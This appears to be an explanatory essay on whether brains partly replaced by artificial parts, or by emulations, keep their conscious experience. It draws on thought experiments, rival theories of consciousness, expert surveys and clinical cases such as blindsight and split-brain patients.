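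It is also unclear how to count minds in whole numbers. In *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, Pruss (2004) imagines a mind and an exact duplicate of it far away. He treats each component and its twin as a single component, which counts as broken if the two ever differ. The paired system has the same functional organisation as the original, so functionalism seems to imply a third mind. If functionalists say that a larger mind absorbs the minds inside it, they count one mind instead of two. Pruss takes this as a reason to reject standard functionalism. A functionalist could look for a rule that excludes the paired system, but until there is one, counts such as 0.85 are at least as doubtful as the count of two.

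### Bishop's clockwork robot

Mallah developed the partial brain thought experiment in response to Bishop's argument against functionalism, which uses the series that ends in a wind-up system. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) starts with a simple machine that Alan Turing described, a wheel that clicks through three positions unless someone applies a brake. With the brake off, it goes through the states 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A counter going from 1 to 6 can match this sequence if we label counts 1 and 4 as the first state, 2 and 5 as the second, and 3 and 6 as the third.

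The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the states of any open physical system, such as a rock, can also be matched to the sequence of states in a computation, because they keep changing and never repeat. If going through the right sequence of states were enough for experience, rocks would have experiences. Functionalists answer that the rock would not have responded correctly to different inputs. This answer relies on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances.

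Bishop argues that counterfactuals cannot matter to experience. He imagines a conscious robot looking at a red square that never changes. Engineers delete, one at a time, the branches of its program that it would have followed if it had seen something else. The robot never uses these branches, so each deletion leaves its activity unchanged. In the end, its program can run through only one fixed sequence. Bishop finds it implausible that deleting an unused branch could alter what the robot experiences, so he concludes that the final robot must see red too. But then anything else that goes through a matching sequence must also see red, and functionalism implies that far too many things have minds.

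Chalmers replies that the deletions would destroy the robot's beliefs. Bishop had partly anticipated this with the case of a fault that makes the robot's camera always register a red square. The robot would stop responding to what was in front of it, but its program and the data it read would be unchanged, so presumably its experience would be too. Chalmers answers that a blind person also fails to respond to light, yet has thoughts that would have gone differently in other circumstances. That isn't true of a humanoid programmed to go through a single series of brain states, and Chalmers thinks it most plausible that such a humanoid isn't conscious.

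### Mallah's partial brain

Mallah, in *The partial brain thought experiment*, thinks this reply is reasonable but incomplete. Engineers could put the clockwork in the robot's visual system, for instance, and leave alone the parts that form beliefs about experience. The robot would still believe that it saw red. If Chalmers insists that conscious beings with working beliefs aren't badly wrong about their own experience, he has to say that the robot does see red, even though its visual system is clockwork.

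Mallah instead denies that such errors are always implausible. Suppose surgeons remove part of a brain and put nothing in its place except devices along the cut edge, which give the neighbouring neurons exactly the signals the missing part would have sent. The remaining tissue behaves as it would have in the whole brain. The surgeons then remove more, until nothing is left. Experience can't stay the same throughout and is unlikely to vanish all at once, so Mallah concludes that it becomes more and more partial.

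Mallah illustrates this with mental arithmetic. A person with an intact brain adds 23 and 45, gets 68, and notes that there was no need to carry a one. A partial brain might be aware only that "2_ plus 4_ equals 6_", and that there was nothing to carry. It has no thought about 3 plus 5, but it doesn't notice a gap, because it receives the same signals at its edge as if the rest of the sum had taken place. Similarly, a brain that has lost its visual system but kept the regions that form beliefs about experience would believe that it could see. Mallah allows that the remaining experience might also become fuzzier, which the brain couldn't detect either.

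This gives functionalists an answer to Bishop. A clockwork part contributes nothing to the computation except a fixed series of signals to its neighbours, so for a functionalist it might as well be missing. As the engineers add clockwork, the robot's experience shrinks part by part without the robot noticing.

Bishop could object that a clockwork part, unlike a missing one, still goes through all the activity of the original. Mallah has shown that functionalists can describe the robots in the middle of the series without contradiction, but not that activity without the right causal relations produces no experience.

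Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, present a more vivid version of Bishop's side of the dispute. They simulated a tiny visual system with two input nodes and five neurons. Green light activated both inputs and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light made only one fire. They recorded the response to green and played it back through a simulated voltage clamp, a device that injects current into a neuron whenever its voltage departs from a set value.

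Under red light during the playback, the clamp supplied the missing current and all five neurons fired. Under green light, the voltages were already correct and the clamp injected nothing. Yet with the clamp on, the neurons could not have responded differently to another colour. If experience depends on counterfactuals, switching on a device that does nothing to the neurons could change what the subject experiences. This is odd, but Chalmers points out that it is hard to see how any physical property affects consciousness, and he doesn't think dispositions are worse candidates than the rest.

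A dualist, who holds that experience is something beyond the physical processes in a brain, could also use Mallah's idea against Chalmers. If only living tissue is linked to experience, then Joe's silicon parts are like missing parts, and his experience shrinks along with his tissue. His belief that nothing has changed is no stranger than the partial brain's belief that it can see. Mallah is a functionalist and doesn't hold this view, but he thinks Chalmers's argument doesn't rule it out.

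Chalmers could answer that Joe, unlike the partial brain, has an intact functional organisation, so only Joe's error is surprising. This will not persuade a dualist who thinks the silicon never produced experience. Mogensen's neural holism is a more serious obstacle, because it implies that the surviving regions don't produce experience separately from the brain-wide pattern.

### Recordings and crude prostheses

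The devices at the edge of Mallah's partial brain only need to send the right signals, not do any of the missing part's work. A recording could supply those signals if events went exactly as they did when it was made. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) describes a thought experiment in which a participant sees a green light and presses a button while scientists record every neuron in her brain. They then force each neuron to repeat its recorded activity, block all the synapses, and finally cut out the visual cortex and keep it firing elsewhere. Her neurons fire identically at every stage, and she presses the button each time.

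If she still sees green at the end, further cuts should make no difference, and a scattering of separate neurons could see green too. If she doesn't, the firing of neurons isn't enough for experience. On Mallah's view, she would lose her experience as soon as the recording controlled every neuron, because no neuron would then influence any other. If it controlled only her visual cortex, she would lose her sight but still believe she could see.

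The view that neurons must influence each other to produce experience also has an odd consequence. *Minds and Material Composition* (Blackmon, 2010) describes a brain in which a computer fires each neuron on a fixed schedule. If the computer stops and the natural connections take over at the same instant, this view implies that the person wakes up, although no neuron's firing has changed. But if neurons don't need to influence each other, then neurons spread between Mars and Venus could together produce an experience if they fired at the right times.

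A recording would soon fail in ordinary life, since it would go on signalling green after the light turned red. A crude prosthesis could last longer by looking up a stored response to its current inputs, without doing the processing that the original tissue did. As long as its outputs were right, the patient would report nothing unusual. Functionalists expect chips that copy every neuron to preserve experience, but they don't have the same reason to expect this of a device that skips processing. If the skipped processing helped produce the patient's experience, they should expect some of that experience to be missing.

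Developers who had modelled only one region of a brain might feed that region recorded signals in place of the rest of the brain. If the region could support any experience, this incomplete emulation would be a partial brain.

### Whether consciousness comes in degrees

Some philosophers think it makes no sense to call one being more conscious than another. The Brains Blog's *The Negative Semantic Argument* discusses animals whose minds have something like the human global workspace, a system that makes information available across the brain. These animals resemble humans closely in some respects and hardly at all in others, but according to the post, it makes no sense to say that their mental states are phenomenally conscious "to some degree". Conscious Entities' *Degrees of consciousness* (2019) reports that the philosopher William Lycan allows degrees for other kinds of consciousness,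 such as perceptual consciousness, but not for phenomenal consciousness.

The view that experience does not come in degrees has some intuitive appeal. A faint pain seems to be as much an experience as a severe one, and it is hard to imagine a state that is only somewhat an experience.

In *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, Lee and Mankowitz reply that "more conscious than" does make sense, and that both sides need to explain why it confuses some competent speakers. In *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023), Andrew Y. Lee argues that the main objections to degrees of consciousness fail. He thinks that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is true, and that most theories imply it does.

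Being a borderline case of consciousness is different from having a small amount of experience. In The Splintered Mind's *One reason I'm worried about my concept* (2009), Schwitzgebel argues that a zygote has no experience, a two-year-old does, and the change between them probably takes a long time. For part of that time, it would be neither quite right nor quite wrong to call the child conscious. Bostrom notes that even if every system either has experience or lacks it, those that have it could have different amounts, just as sticks come in different lengths.

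Mallah's view doesn't require degrees of consciousness for most of the series. Each remaining component could be fully conscious while the total shrank, and the question of a sharp boundary would arise only when the last one was lost. Bostrom's view requires degrees in the quantity of experience, which are more unusual, and everyday examples don't establish them. When people fall asleep or go under anaesthetic, their experience becomes fragmented and diffuse, but Bostrom admits that it isn't obvious whether its quantity changes as well as its quality.

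### What would happen to pain

Suppose a faulty emulation is in pain. In Bostrom's example, the quantity of a pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3 units while the pain feels exactly the same. If amounts of pain add up across subjects, this is an improvement, just as it would be if fewer people were suffering. But the emulation would find the pain no easier to bear, would rate it the same, and would beg just as urgently for it to stop. Someone could detect the difference only by examining the hardware, and only if they already knew how hardware determines quantity.

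The hardware could also increase the amount of pain. On Bostrom's account, if engineers run two complete copies in parallel as a precaution against failure, there are two experiences, and any pain occurs twice. There is still only one experience if they instead double each gate and rejoin the outputs immediately.

On Mallah's account, the harm depends on which parts are missing, so the proportion of the brain that remains is a poor guide to how much it can suffer. An emulation without the processing that makes pain unpleasant might complain of agony and feel little or nothing. One that couldn't remember that the pain was brief last time, or understand that it would soon end, might suffer more than the original person would have. If the parts that control speech were missing and a recording supplied their output, the emulation could keep chatting pleasantly while the rest of the brain was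 in pain.

The removed part could also be at risk. If a laboratory kept it alive, or ran a model of it, and sent it the signals it would normally receive, it would itself be a partial brain. If it was large enough to have experience and included the processing that makes pain unpleasant, it could suffer without remembering why or being able to tell anyone.

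## What theories of consciousness predict for a partly artificial brain

Whether an artificial part leaves a gap in someone's experience depends on what the original tissue contributed, and theories of consciousness disagree about that. Suppose surgeons replace a patient's entire visual cortex, which analyses signals from the eyes, with a chip. For any input, the chip sends the rest of the brain the same signals the tissue would have sent, at the same moments. The patient describes a red apple as accurately as before, catches a ball as easily and reports no change. The theories below all agree about this behaviour but disagree about whether the patient still has visual experience.

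Whether the patient sees normally may depend on how the chip works. It could copy every neuron of the old cortex or reach the same outputs by a shorter calculation. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, draws a similar distinction for whole brains. Input-output functionalists hold that a system has a mind if its outputs depend on its inputs in the right way, whatever its internal wiring. Mainstream functionalists think the wiring matters too, so they can be confident that the patient sees normally only if the chip copies the neurons. Pelczar defends the input-output view, on which even a computer that looked up every response in a set of spreadsheets would have a mind. On that view, the patient sees normally with either kind of chip.

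### An exact chip

According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious if it is available to many other processes, such as reasoning, speech and movement. In popular versions, sensory and frontal areas compete for resources, and the winning content becomes conscious. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, treats this competition as a detail of how human brains make content available, because the theory itself is only about availability. On this reading, the patient still sees the apple, because the chip's signals are available to the same processes as the cortex's were, even if the chip takes shortcuts that the cortex did not.

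Higher-order theorists say that a perception of red is conscious if the person also has a suitable thought about that perception. Many of them think such thoughts depend largely on the front of the brain, which the surgeons have left alone, so the patient would still have them. David Rosenthal holds that the thought alone determines what the experience is like, even if it occurs without the perception. On his version, the patient would experience red even if nothing in the chip counted as a perception. Other versions require both the thought and the perception, and a chip that uses shortcuts might not contain the right kind of perceptual state.

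Rosenthal's version would also undercut Schwitzgebel's account of how the half-silicon Joe could be wrong about his own experience. If the judgment Joe's introspection module produces is the kind of thought Rosenthal means, then forming that judgment is enough for Joe to have the experience, so he is right about it.

According to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory of local recurrent processing, visual experience arises in the visual cortex. Signals from the eyes first pass forward through the visual areas, which can categorise an object without the person seeing it. Experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones and activity circulates between them. If the pattern of signalling is what matters, a chip with the same loops would probably preserve sight. But engineers could in principle replace the loops with a long series of one-way steps that gave the same outputs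 over any limited period. On Lamme's theory, a patient with that chip would describe an apple without consciously seeing it.

An experiment that George Sperling published in 1960 gives one reason to think that people see more than they can report. As Mandelbaum describes it, subjects briefly saw an array of letters, such as three rows of four. If a cue then picked out one row, they could report three or four letters from it, whichever row it was. Without a cue, they could report only three or four letters from the whole array. Block concludes that they experienced all twelve letters but had access to only a few, though other researchers dispute this. The patient would get the same score, because the chip would hold the letters and pass on the ones in the cued row. We therefore couldn't tell from the score whether the patient had experienced the rest.

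Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi devised, makes experience depend on physical causes and effects. Tononi argues that every experience is unified, so its physical basis must be a set of parts that affect one another as a whole. A quantity called $\Phi$ measures how much of this causal power would disappear if someone cut the system at its weakest point. A simplified version is

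$$\Phi = \min_{\text{cuts}}\,(I_{\text{whole}} - I_{\text{cut}}),$$

where $I$ is how many bits of information the system's present state carries about its next state, and each cut removes the influence of one part on another.

Suppose two units, A and B, start on or off at random and copy each other at every step. Their present state completely determines their next state, so $I_{\text{whole}}$ is 2 bits. Cutting the connection in either direction makes one unit's next state unpredictable and leaves 1 bit, so $\Phi = 2 - 1 = 1$. If A instead takes its state from an outside source while B still copies A, the pair's present state predicts only B's next state, and $I_{\text{whole}}$ is 1 bit. B no longer influences A, so a cut in that direction loses nothing and $\Phi = 1 - 1 = 0$. The full measure is more complicated, but it also gives zero when influence runs in only one direction.

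A digital computer can simulate the first pair by storing A and B as numbers in memory. A processor reads the two numbers, swaps them and repeats. The numbers go through the right sequence, but the memory cells don't act on each other as the two units did. $\Phi$ depends on the transistors and wires, where influence passes through a few narrow channels. Tononi and his colleagues therefore conclude that an ordinary computer would have almost no experience, whatever program it ran.

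The theory also holds that where possible systems overlap, only the one with the highest $\Phi$ is conscious. In the patient, that system would probably be the remaining brain tissue. An ordinary digital chip would lie outside it and supply signals much as the eyes do, so the patient would lose most or all visual experience. Other experiences might change too, because the theory ties the character of an experience to the structure of the whole system. A chip whose physical components affected one another as neurons do could preserve much more of the patient's experience. Critics object that nobody can test this prediction by asking the patient, who would say the same things with either chip.

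Block's biological view starts from neurons' conversion of signals from electrical to chemical form and back. If visual experience depends on this conversion in the visual cortex, the patient has lost it, since the chip uses chemical signals only at its edges. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, doubts that the conversion explains experience. Brains may use it simply because it works well. Purely electrical connections are fast but hard to modify through learning, and a brain that relied only on spreading chemicals would probably be too slow for a complex animal.

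Godfrey-Smith thinks experience depends on both signalling between individual cells and large-scale patterns in the nervous system, such as the electrical oscillations that researchers record from the scalp. Some of the evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers showed flies two objects flickering at different rates. Oscillations in the flies' brains synchronised with the flicker of the object they were attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger object, but when the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the smaller one more attractive, the oscillations tended to synchronise with that one instead.

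A chip that reproduced only the signals between cells would leave out the replaced cells' contribution to the brain's oscillations. This might affect more than vision, because Godfrey-Smith thinks these oscillations support a person's whole state at a given moment, including mood and bodily awareness. Block has raised a good objection: if the oscillations matter so much, flickering electric lights should have obvious effects on experience. Godfrey-Smith concedes he has no ready answer.

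The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. His *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* argues that brains do not separate neatly into software and hardware, and *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (Seth, 2026) links consciousness to life rather than computation. On this view, the patient no longer sees if every part that contributes to an experience has to be alive, but might still see with the chip if only the organism has to be. Kleiner's *Defining Biological Naturalism* adds that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems, in which case an artificial part could have them too.

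### A slightly inaccurate chip

Now suppose the chip sends its signals 20 milliseconds late, shifts reds slightly towards orange and responds too weakly to faint objects.

According to global workspace theory, these errors matter only if they change what the rest of the brain receives, so the patient can report many of them. The apple looks more orange, and the patient may say so if their memory of red doesn't depend on the chip. The weak signals could do more damage. If a signal must outcompete others to become conscious, a small loss of strength could make a faint object vanish from experience. The patient might not notice, but an eye test would reveal the loss.

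According to higher-order theories, the error's effect on experience depends on whether it changes what the patient thinks they are seeing. On Rosenthal's version, the apple looks the same if the patient still thinks it is the same red as before. But a small fault could prevent the patient from forming any thought about seeing the apple. They would then have no visual experience of it, even if they could still reach for it accurately.

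Under Lamme's theory, the chip's loops and its outputs could fail separately. If only the output stage is faulty, the patient might see a red apple and call it orange. If delays inside the chip stop activity from circulating, the patient might see nothing and still call the apple red.

According to integrated information theory, an implant's contribution to consciousness depends mostly on its physical structure rather than on how accurately it reproduces the function of the neurons it replaces. A perfectly accurate digital chip would contribute almost nothing, while a crude one with dense physical feedback might contribute a good deal, though the resulting experience could be strange. A surgeon who accepted the theory might therefore reasonably choose a visual implant that did worse on eye tests.

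The delay is a particular problem if Godfrey-Smith is right about oscillations. At 25 cycles per second, a frequency in the range linked to attention in flies, one cycle lasts 40 milliseconds. Signals that arrive 20 milliseconds late are half a cycle out of step with the surrounding tissue, while a delay of 1 millisecond would shift them by only a fortieth of a cycle. The brain might adapt to a constant delay, but adapting to a varying one would be harder. The chip's accuracy matters less on Block's and Seth's views, although faulty signals could still disturb experiences that depend on the remaining tissue.

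| Theory | What visual experience needs | Exact chip | Slightly inaccurate chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Visual content available across the brain | Unchanged | Altered or missing content, often reportable |
| Higher-order | A suitable thought about one's own perception | Unchanged on some versions | Unchanged unless the thought changes |
| Local recurrent processing | Feedback loops in visual areas | Unchanged with loops, lost without them | Depends on the loops; reports may be wrong |
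| Integrated information | Parts that physically affect one another | Mostly lost if the chip is digital | Much the same as with an exact chip |
| Block's biological view | Electrical and chemical signalling | Probably lost | Probably lost |
| Neural dynamics | Cell-to-cell signals and large-scale patterns | Altered, perhaps beyond vision | Altered further if timing is off |
| Biological naturalism | Life, in the part or in the organism | Lost or preserved, depending on which | Same, with possible disturbance elsewhere |

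### Whether a chip could match living tissue

A chip that exactly duplicates the function of the brain tissue it replaces may be impossible. Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that only a narrow range of things could perform the brain's functions, because evolution has entangled information processing with metabolism. Seth repeats one of Cao's examples, nitric oxide, which carries signals by diffusing through cell membranes. A silicon part would have to detect it in an unfeasibly large number of places. Seth adds that some electrical spikes protect neurons from the build-up of harmful molecules, so a neuron's signalling partly serves to keep it alive.

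The neuron may not be the right unit to replace. Cao notes that a single branch of a neuron can sometimes release neurotransmitter with little or no effect on the cell body. Astrocytes, a type of support cell, help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including startle responses. A replacement would also have to change with use as the tissue does, or it would respond wrongly later. Engineers might try to simulate all the chemistry, but simulating even two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes a huge amount of computation.

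Replacing the whole visual cortex at once would avoid some of this, since the chip would have to exchange real chemicals only with the tissue around it. But nitric oxide spreads regardless of how neurons are connected, and dopamine and noradrenaline act over large areas, so reproducing each connection at the border would not be enough.

As Pelczar explains, Cao thinks biology has a function that nothing else can perform, whereas Block thinks it contributes something to consciousness besides its function. Cao does not claim that a chip that exactly reproduced biology's function would lack experience. Cao is more optimistic about reproducing narrow abilities under restricted conditions, where fewer of the tissue's properties matter.

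Seth gives an engineering example of how function can become tied to material. Adrian Thompson designed circuits on reconfigurable chips by a process modelled on natural selection. Some depended on their position relative to the chip's power supply, and others on the temperature of the room. Someone who copied only the circuit diagram would have missed part of what made these circuits work. Brains have evolved for far longer and may contain many more such dependencies.

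Godfrey-Smith doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes sense, because functional similarity comes in degrees and new material will always alter the timing a little. As more parts are replaced, the differences add up, and experience could change or fade. Chalmers has replied that an artificial part's errors only have to stay within the neurons' own noise, and Sandberg and Bostrom say much the same about whole emulations. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change as they work, so small departures would compound over time. The part therefore has to learn like a neuron as well as respond like one, but it doesn't follow that the patient would end up outside the range of ways their original brain might have developed.

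Mandelbaum raises a related problem for emulations that reproduce only the connectome, or wiring diagram. Neuromodulators can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence an entire circuit, and in the worm *C. elegans* they affect every neuron and synapse. Drugs can quickly cause sleep or hallucinations, probably without changing the wiring. Mandelbaum concludes that anyone who wants to explain these effects must either accept a biological theory or become a "subneural functionalist", who thinks the functions that matter occur below the level of whole neurons. Emulation would then require far more detail than its supporters hope, perhaps down to individual molecules.

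This is a strong argument against relying on wiring alone, but many supporters of emulation, including participants in the 2007 Oxford workshop, already expected to need more. A functionalist can add a neuromodulator to the model as another variable without copying every molecule. A chip built from a wiring diagram alone might respond in the same way whether the patient was drowsy or alert.

Mandelbaum also suggests that an emulation without feelings might have no desires, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. It might then do nothing on its own, and on some theories it would not have beliefs either. The inactivity would be visible, unlike a loss of experience that left behaviour unchanged.

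### Parts that work more like neurons

Neuromorphic hardware might answer some of these objections, because many designs communicate in spikes or use continuously varying signals, as brains do. In *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal*, Benitez, Pennartz and Senn (2024) accept that ordinary computer chips are too unlike neurons to replace them one by one, but think that flexible, carbon-based neuromorphic materials could eventually come close enough to remove any objection in principle.

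In one thought experiment, a baby's cortex is degenerating, which impairs movement and speech. Doctors implant a soft neuromorphic chip that receives information about touch, body position and the speech muscles, along with sights and sounds from smart glasses and earplugs. The chip stimulates the child's muscles, and the child's blood sugar regulates the chip's energy supply. The chip's connections change as the child learns, so the two develop together. It may also learn to predict and represent the child's feelings, using components modelled on brain areas involved in pain and emotion. Researchers then combine what they have learned from many such patients to build a complete artificial brain and put it in a robot.

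Benitez and colleagues argue that if every piece of an artificial brain can help produce a patient's conscious experience, there is no reason the complete artificial brain could not be conscious. That premise is disputed, because even if a child with a chip moved, spoke and felt normally, their experience might come entirely from the remaining tissue. If the child grows up with the chip, it does not have to match a mature cortex. For the same reason, nobody could say whether the child's experience was what it would have been without the disease.

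Theories of consciousness differ on how much neuromorphic parts would help. Under integrated information theory, they could make a large difference because their components physically affect one another. Godfrey-Smith allows that an artificial system could be conscious if it physically had brain-like patterns of activity rather than merely modelling them. Block would presumably require chemical signalling as well, and a strict biological naturalist would require something alive. Seth points out, however, that the more a chip's function depends on its physical properties, the harder it is to move that function to other hardware. An emulation that needed such a chip could not be copied as freely as ordinary software.

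### How specialists divide

The largest relevant survey is the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 of the 7,685 invited philosophers completed (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*). One of its questions was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" (PhilPeople, *Survey questions*). A random sixth of the respondents had to consider this question, and others could choose to. Of the roughly 1,000 who answered, 54.2 percent accepted or leaned towards death, 27.5 percent accepted or leaned towards survival, and 18.4 percent gave another answer.

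The uploading question is about survival, so the answers don't show how many philosophers think an emulation would be conscious. On consciousness itself, a third of respondents favoured functionalism, more than any other option offered. Asked which groups have some conscious members, 39.2 percent included future AI systems and 26.8 percent rejected them. For a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, 35.2 percent chose survival and 40.1 percent chose death. Respondents were more pessimistic about uploading than about teletransportation, perhaps because some of them doubt that a digital copy would have experience.

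People who work on preserving bodies and brains are more hopeful. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* reports a survey from April to June 2025, in which 22 of 46 invited practitioners took part. McKenzie and colleagues asked them about emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming that it was complete and done optimally, on neuromorphic hardware if necessary. Sixteen (73 percent) at least leaned towards expecting it to be revival and allow continuity of experience, including thirteen who mostly or fully expected this. Five (23 percent) at least leaned against, including four who mostly or fully expected that it would not, and one was unsure.

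With so few respondents, one person changes the result by more than four percentage points. Even if they had been a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the favourable share would run from about 52 to 87 percent. The respondents had also chosen to work in the field, which probably attracts optimists. The question combined revival with continuity of experience and ruled out a poor emulation, so the answers provide little evidence about early attempts.

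The Digital Minds Newsletter reports a 2025 survey in which its editors asked 67 experts how digital minds might develop. The experts expected the total welfare capacity of digital minds to grow rapidly once the first ones existed. This forecast does not show which theory of consciousness is correct.

These surveys can show serious disagreement in which neither side is a fringe, but not how likely a particular patient would be to lose their sight. Bourget and Chalmers decline to claim that philosophers' opinions are a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophy converges on it. The questions about uploading and revival also concerned complete emulation, so they don't show what respondents would say about a brain with one artificial region, or about a chip that was slightly wrong.

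## Patients with damaged or disconnected brain regions

Theories of consciousness disagree about which parts of the brain are necessary for experience. Medicine provides some direct evidence, because disease and surgery sometimes destroy or disconnect large regions in people who can still describe their experience.

### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons performed the first hemispherectomy, the removal of a whole cerebral hemisphere, in the late 1920s, and they now use it mostly for severe epilepsy that starts on one damaged side of the brain. In a related operation, hemispherotomy, they cut the hemisphere's connections but leave it in the skull with its blood supply intact. Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, notes that these patients are conscious by any ordinary medical standard, and that some have finished college and held regular jobs.

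Others are badly impaired. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) reports IQ scores for 22 people who had had a hemispherotomy. The scores range from 47 to 102, with a median of 77, compared with a population average of 100. The woman who scored highest had one of the largest lesions in the group. IQ measures ability rather than experience, but a person who can hold a job and describe their day presumably has a fairly rich mental life.

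Most of these patients had been ill for years before surgery, many of them from birth, so the healthy hemisphere had time to take over work from the other. The Wada test, which doctors use to plan epilepsy surgery, leaves no time for this adjustment. Doctors inject a barbiturate into one carotid artery, which anesthetizes most of the hemisphere on that side for a few minutes, and test the patient's language and memory while it is inactive. The patient does worse than usual but stays awake and responsive, and Blackmon points out that some patients later describe the experience online. The drug usually misses the area supplied by one of the three main arteries, so the test rarely shuts down a whole hemisphere.

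This evidence suggests that experience can survive the loss of some large parts of the brain. An emulation that lacked a tenth of its neurons might still have a rich experience, but this would depend on which tenth was missing, since even a small injury to the brainstem can cause a coma.

But these patients' remaining tissue is mostly healthy, whereas an early emulation might have a small error in every neuron, for example because its designers left out a neuromodulator. Losing half the cortex does not abolish consciousness, but general anaesthetics do, even though they leave the brain's wiring in place. A mind may therefore tolerate missing parts but not a slight fault everywhere.

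### Losses that patients do not notice

Glannon (2023), in *Reconsidering the Many Disorders of Consciousness*, distinguishes disorders of the level of consciousness, such as delirium, from disorders of its content. Disorders of content more closely resemble partial consciousness, because the patient may be fully awake but unaware of things other people would notice.

After a stroke in the right hemisphere, a patient may develop spatial neglect, ignoring everything on their left and sometimes leaving out the left side of whatever they draw. *Illuminating consciousness* notes that neglect often comes with anosognosia, an unawareness of one's own deficit. Some patients with anosognosia insist that a paralysed arm is moving normally.

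Patients with Anton's syndrome are blind because of damage to the visual cortex on both sides of the brain, but they say they can see. They may describe a visitor's clothes incorrectly and blame the lighting when they walk into a chair. People who go blind in other ways often keep their visual imagery and dreams, and some have vivid hallucinations, so patients with Anton's syndrome may be mistaking imagery for sight. If so, they do have visual experience and are wrong about where it comes from, although they appear to have lost a huge amount of experience without noticing.

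In blindsight, the patient denies seeing but can use some visual information. Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described the best-known case in 1974. Surgeons had removed part of a man's right visual cortex, and he said he saw nothing in most of the left half of his visual field. When the researchers persuaded him to guess, he could point to spots of light there and tell vertical lines from horizontal ones. Some critics think such patients have faint visual experiences but are reluctant to call them seeing.

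The table compares these patients with Chalmers's half-silicon Joe, on the assumption that his experience has faded.

| Case | Use of visual information | Visual experience | Says they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness from eye damage | None | Imagery and dreams only | No |
| Anton's syndrome | None | Unclear, perhaps imagery | Yes |
| Blindsight (blind area) | Limited, when guessing | None, or very faint | No |
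| Joe | Normal | Faded | Yes |

None of these patients is like Joe, the subject of Chalmers's thought experiment, who functions normally but is wrong about his own experience. Patients with Anton's syndrome falsely report that they can see, but asking them to count fingers exposes the error. Patients with blindsight have lost visual experience and kept some visual information, but they report the loss correctly, and their remaining abilities are far weaker than normal sight. In both conditions the damage has changed the brain's functional organisation, so these patients don't refute Chalmers's claim about minds that work properly. The cases show that people can be badly wrong about themselves, but they don't settle whether an exact functional copy of a brain could be wrong in the same way.

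These patients are a better guide to faulty emulations, which would also have an altered functional organisation. For a subject to lose sight without noticing, both the processes that support vision and those that would detect its loss must usually fail. A large stroke can disrupt both, and so could an error in a neuron model used throughout an emulation. Like the patients, though, such an emulation would probably fail some test of what it could see.

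### Split-brain patients

Surgeons sometimes treat epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Each hemisphere still controls the opposite hand and receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field. In most people, the left hemisphere also controls speech.

In the classic experiments, patients looked at the centre of a screen while a word or picture appeared briefly on the left. They said they had seen nothing, but could pick out the matching object with their left hand. One drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after "Texas" appeared on the left, and could not explain why.

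Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, found similar effects in three patients after surgeons had completely cut their corpus callosum. The researchers touched the fingers of one blindfolded patient, TJ. She located all 26 touches when she answered with the hand they had touched, but only 4 of 30 when she had to show the matching place on the other hand. She would have got about 7 or 8 of those 30 right by guessing. When they put an object in her left hand and asked her to name it, she insisted that she felt nothing there.

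The first task had shown that her left hand could feel perfectly well, but her speaking hemisphere had no access to what it felt. TJ was also wrong about the cause of another problem. She struggled to arrange coloured blocks with her right hand and said something was wrong with her vision, then quickly built most of the patterns with her left. She made only two attempts with her right hand, so this is an anecdote, but it suggests that a person with a faulty implant might sincerely complain about the wrong part of their brain.

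A fourth patient, BT, had kept about a centimetre of the corpus callosum at the back. Bekir and colleagues expected him to pass only the visual tests, but he passed all the tests. They first tested him almost six years after surgery, so his brain may have learned to send other kinds of information through the remaining fibres. Some earlier patients with a similar remnant showed deficits when tested within months of surgery. A small remnant may therefore be enough to keep a brain working as one, at least once the brain has had time to adapt.

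The experiments don't settle how many subjects of experience a split-brain patient has. The traditional answer is two, one of which cannot speak. Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged it in *Split brain* (2017), a study of two patients. Neither could compare pictures across the two halves of the visual field, but both could report, by speech or with either hand, that something had appeared on either side. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the patients had divided perception but undivided consciousness.

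Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) reply that the hemispheres may be giving each other cues. For example, one hemisphere might slightly move the eyes or face, a signal the other had learned to interpret in the years since surgery. Information might also cross through deeper structures that surgery left intact, and each hemisphere has some control over the upper arm on its own side. Two subjects who shared information in these ways could appear to be one.

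Researchers from both camps reviewed the dispute together in *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) and agreed that there wasn't enough evidence to settle it. Outside the laboratory, the patients behave normally and say they feel unchanged. De Haan and colleagues think a second conscious subject would probably have made itself known. But the speaking hemisphere would say it felt unchanged whether or not the other hemisphere had separate experiences. Soon after surgery, some patients have a hand that seems to act by itself and may reach for clothes they don't want to wear. According to *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, they regard this as an annoying fault in the limb and don't report a second personality.

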